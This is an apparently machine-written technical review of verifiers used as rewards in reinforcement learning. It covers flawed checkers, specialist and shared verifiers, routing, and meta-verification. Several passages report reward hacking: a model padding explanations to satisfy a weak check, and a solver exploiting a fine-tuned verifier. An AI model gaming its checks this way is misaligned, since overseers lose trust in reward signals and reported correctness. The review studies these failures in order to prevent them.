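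One of the flawed verifiers checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant additions. After 150 training steps, the reward was 0.940, but the true score on unseen programs had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. With the true score as the reward, the same amount of training raised that score to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

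Before training, the team measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher. This measure is a counterpart of AUROC, and guessing also gives 50%. The check on sufficient features ranked the worse explanation higher in 20.8% of pairs. A verifier that looked only at the decision did so in 50.4%, but training with it left the true score at 0.714, close to the start, because nearly every explanation earned the full reward and the model had almost nothing to learn from. The check on sufficient features ranked explanations better but did at least as much harm, because its errors favoured something the model could easily produce.

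Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and settings. The check on sufficient features lowered the true score in all 10 comparisons with exact rewards, and in 7 of them by more than two standard errors. The size of the loss varied in ways they could not explain, so their advance audit predicts the kind of failure better than its size.

A similar mismatch between a verifier's accuracy and its usefulness as a reward occurred in ordinary mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a rule-based checker first and passed the answers it rejected to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning that model for verification, along with a fuller prompt, raised its precision on these answers from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But the solver trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged at best 55.6% across six mathematics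 tests, compared with 57.3% with the original model and 55.0% with rules alone. The solver had found a weakness in the fine-tuned verifier, which began giving it higher rewards than GPT-4o, the team's independent judge, would have given.

A verifier meant for training therefore needs to be tested in training as well as on fixed items. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) does both, comparing a rule-based checker and 13 models on 168 items before the training runs. It found that using a strong model as the verifier mattered most when the answers were hard to check.

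A short trial can miss a later fall in correctness. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), acceptance and correctness both rose at first, but correctness later fell while acceptance kept rising. The paper also constructs three different rules for which responses are correct, all of which produce the same training record. The team cannot tell from the verifier's verdicts which rule applies, so it needs an independent check.

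Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the solver's own outputs at the start and end of training, and plotting a trusted score beside the reward. Occasional correction with a trusted reward may not be enough. In one controlled study they describe, using a trusted reward every 10 steps meant that training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required one every 2 steps.

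### Uneven transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks

A reward also changes abilities that the verifier never scores. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin and colleagues varied the training prompts as well as the reward, using 5,000 prompts at a time. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model, answer checker and reward model described earlier. HumanEval tests short programs, and AlpacaEval 2 tests open-ended replies.

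| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Half of each, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Half of each, answer checker for mathematics and reward model for conversation | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 |

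Training on conversation produced over 90% of the gain that training on mathematics did on MATH500, and about 60% on the harder AIME. For open-ended replies, though, training on mathematics produced less than half of the gain that training on conversation did. The pattern was the same with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Part of the transfer to mathematics may have little to do with the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards improved an earlier Qwen model by 21.4 points on the same benchmark, perhaps because training brought out abilities it already had. When Yin and colleagues repeated four of their set-ups with a Llama model, its MATH500 score changed by −1.0 to +4.2 points. The conversation prompts also included technical material, with 24% concerning technology and computing.

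These results are for solvers, and a verifier might transfer differently. Still, they suggest that someone choosing a shared reward should test it directly on open-ended tasks, because good results in mathematics and code are weak evidence of good results there.

### A specialist proof verifier with a second check

DeepSeek chose a specialist verifier for written proofs, which have no final answer to compare. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) gathered 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. The team used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to list a proof's faults and then score it. If the output was in the right format, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's.

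This reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if the fault it describes does not exist, a weakness that consensus filtering shares. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. The verifier's reward became

(1 − |s′ − s|) × m

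where m is the meta-verifier's grade, from 0 to 1. A right score backed by an imaginary fault now earns little or nothing. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed equally accurate. However, the grades came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so part of the rise could be reward hacking. Expert grades on a fresh sample would show how much.

Reviewing a criticism is easier than finding a fault, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and a vote among the meta-verifier's outputs decides whether each analysis that reports a fault holds up. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, the proof gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training,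 this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

In its highest-compute setting, the final model checked each candidate proof 64 times. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam for undergraduates, according to mathematicians who assessed the proofs. This is good evidence that the verifier helped produce sound proofs, but the paper doesn't report its false-alarm or missed-error rates.

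The verifier's instructions would also fit badly elsewhere. They require a proof of any published result that a solution cites, which is reasonable in a competition, but the same rule would reject every factual claim that rests on a source. The second check could carry over more easily. For instance, it could test whether a passage that a claim verifier quotes exists and supports its verdict.

### Several verifiers behind a router

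Using this kind of specialist in every domain requires a router, a program or model that decides which verifier gets each item. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents*, describe such a set of verifiers for a search agent at the Chinese company Tencent. Exact matching handles questions with one definite answer, and a sandbox runs programs against tests. When an answer can take many valid forms, a separate reward model for mathematics, logic or science judges whether it matches the reference. Another reward model, trained on preferences between pairs of responses, scores the search tasks.

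Routing is easy here because the team sorted the training tasks by domain in advance. The study does not compare these verifiers with a single shared one. The closest comparison it makes is between teachers, which are models whose word-by-word probabilities the agent learns to match. Four specialist teachers gave better results than one general teacher on 16 of 18 benchmarks, including 74.2% against 69.9% on a coding test. The general teacher did better on AIME, with 70.0% against 66.3%. This is only indirect evidence about verifiers, because teachers demonstrate how to solve problems.

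In use, the router will sometimes choose wrongly. Let S be the accuracy of the right specialist, W the accuracy of the wrong one on the same items, and A the accuracy of a shared verifier. If the router errs on a share m of items, several verifiers are more accurate when

m < (S − A) / (S − W)

In Su and colleagues' safety results, the specialist scored 1.2 points above the judge trained on the plain mixture and 20 points above a judge trained only on mathematics. If misrouted safety items went to the mathematics judge, a routing error rate above 6% would more than cancel the specialist's lead over the mixture judge. On code, the specialist led the mixture judge by 2.3 points and the mathematics judge by 5.5, so the limit would be 42%. These limits rest on single training runs, but they show that routing accuracy matters most where the standards differ most.

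Scores from different verifiers also need a common scale. In the last row of the table from Yin and colleagues, the answer checker scored the mathematics half and the reward model scored the conversation half. The team divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's. This version did slightly better in mathematics than a run that used the reward model for both halves, but a repeat of that run scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME, which removes the difference. The version with two verifiers was 6 to 7.5 points worse on AlpacaEval 2 than either run that used only the reward model. The cause could be the use of two rewards or just the scaling.

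A router can also use the first verdict to decide which items to check again. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a fast rule-based checker and has a small language model recheck the answers it rejects. If the checker and the model err independently at the MATH-500 rates given earlier, rechecking would cut wrong rejections from 10.4% to 1.7%. But the model would also recheck every wrong answer and accept 33.6% of them, whereas the rules alone accepted none. One version in the paper uses the rechecks to estimate how often the rules wrongly reject answers and corrects the training updates accordingly.

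Three 7-billion-parameter specialists take three times the memory of one shared verifier of that size, but each item passes through only one of them, so running them doesn't cost three times as much. Labelling is the bigger expense, since every specialist needs enough labels in its own domain, and DeepSeek needed mathematicians to produce its labels. Specialists are easier to maintain because a team can retrain one without affecting the others, whereas any change to a shared verifier calls for new tests in every domain.

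Mixed tasks such as the road-layout one are a reason not to use a router, because splitting the trace can hide errors in how the pieces fit together. But no study described here has measured whether a shared verifier catches more of these errors.

A shared verifier's blind spots can affect every domain at once, so a solver that finds one in mathematics might exploit it in code as well. Separate specialists don't necessarily avoid this, because they may start from the same base model. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine frontier models acting as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. By the usual formula, n votes with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ρ was about 0.44. If two verifiers each miss 20% of errors, they would both miss the same 4% if they were independent, but 11% at that correlation.

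One shared verifier is the better choice if some domains have too few labels to train a specialist and the held-out test shows a clear gain over the base model in those domains. It must also perform nearly as well as the specialists in the other domains and receive the right criterion for each part of a task. The case for a shared verifier is stronger when most tasks mix domains.

Several verifiers are better if each domain has plenty of labels or an exact checker, most tasks each involve only one domain, and the router's error rate stays below the limit above. An overseer can combine both approaches by using tests and specialists on the parts of a trace and a shared verifier on the whole. The shared verifier then has to catch errors that the others miss without adding too many false alarms. A tester can count both on the same set of marked traces.
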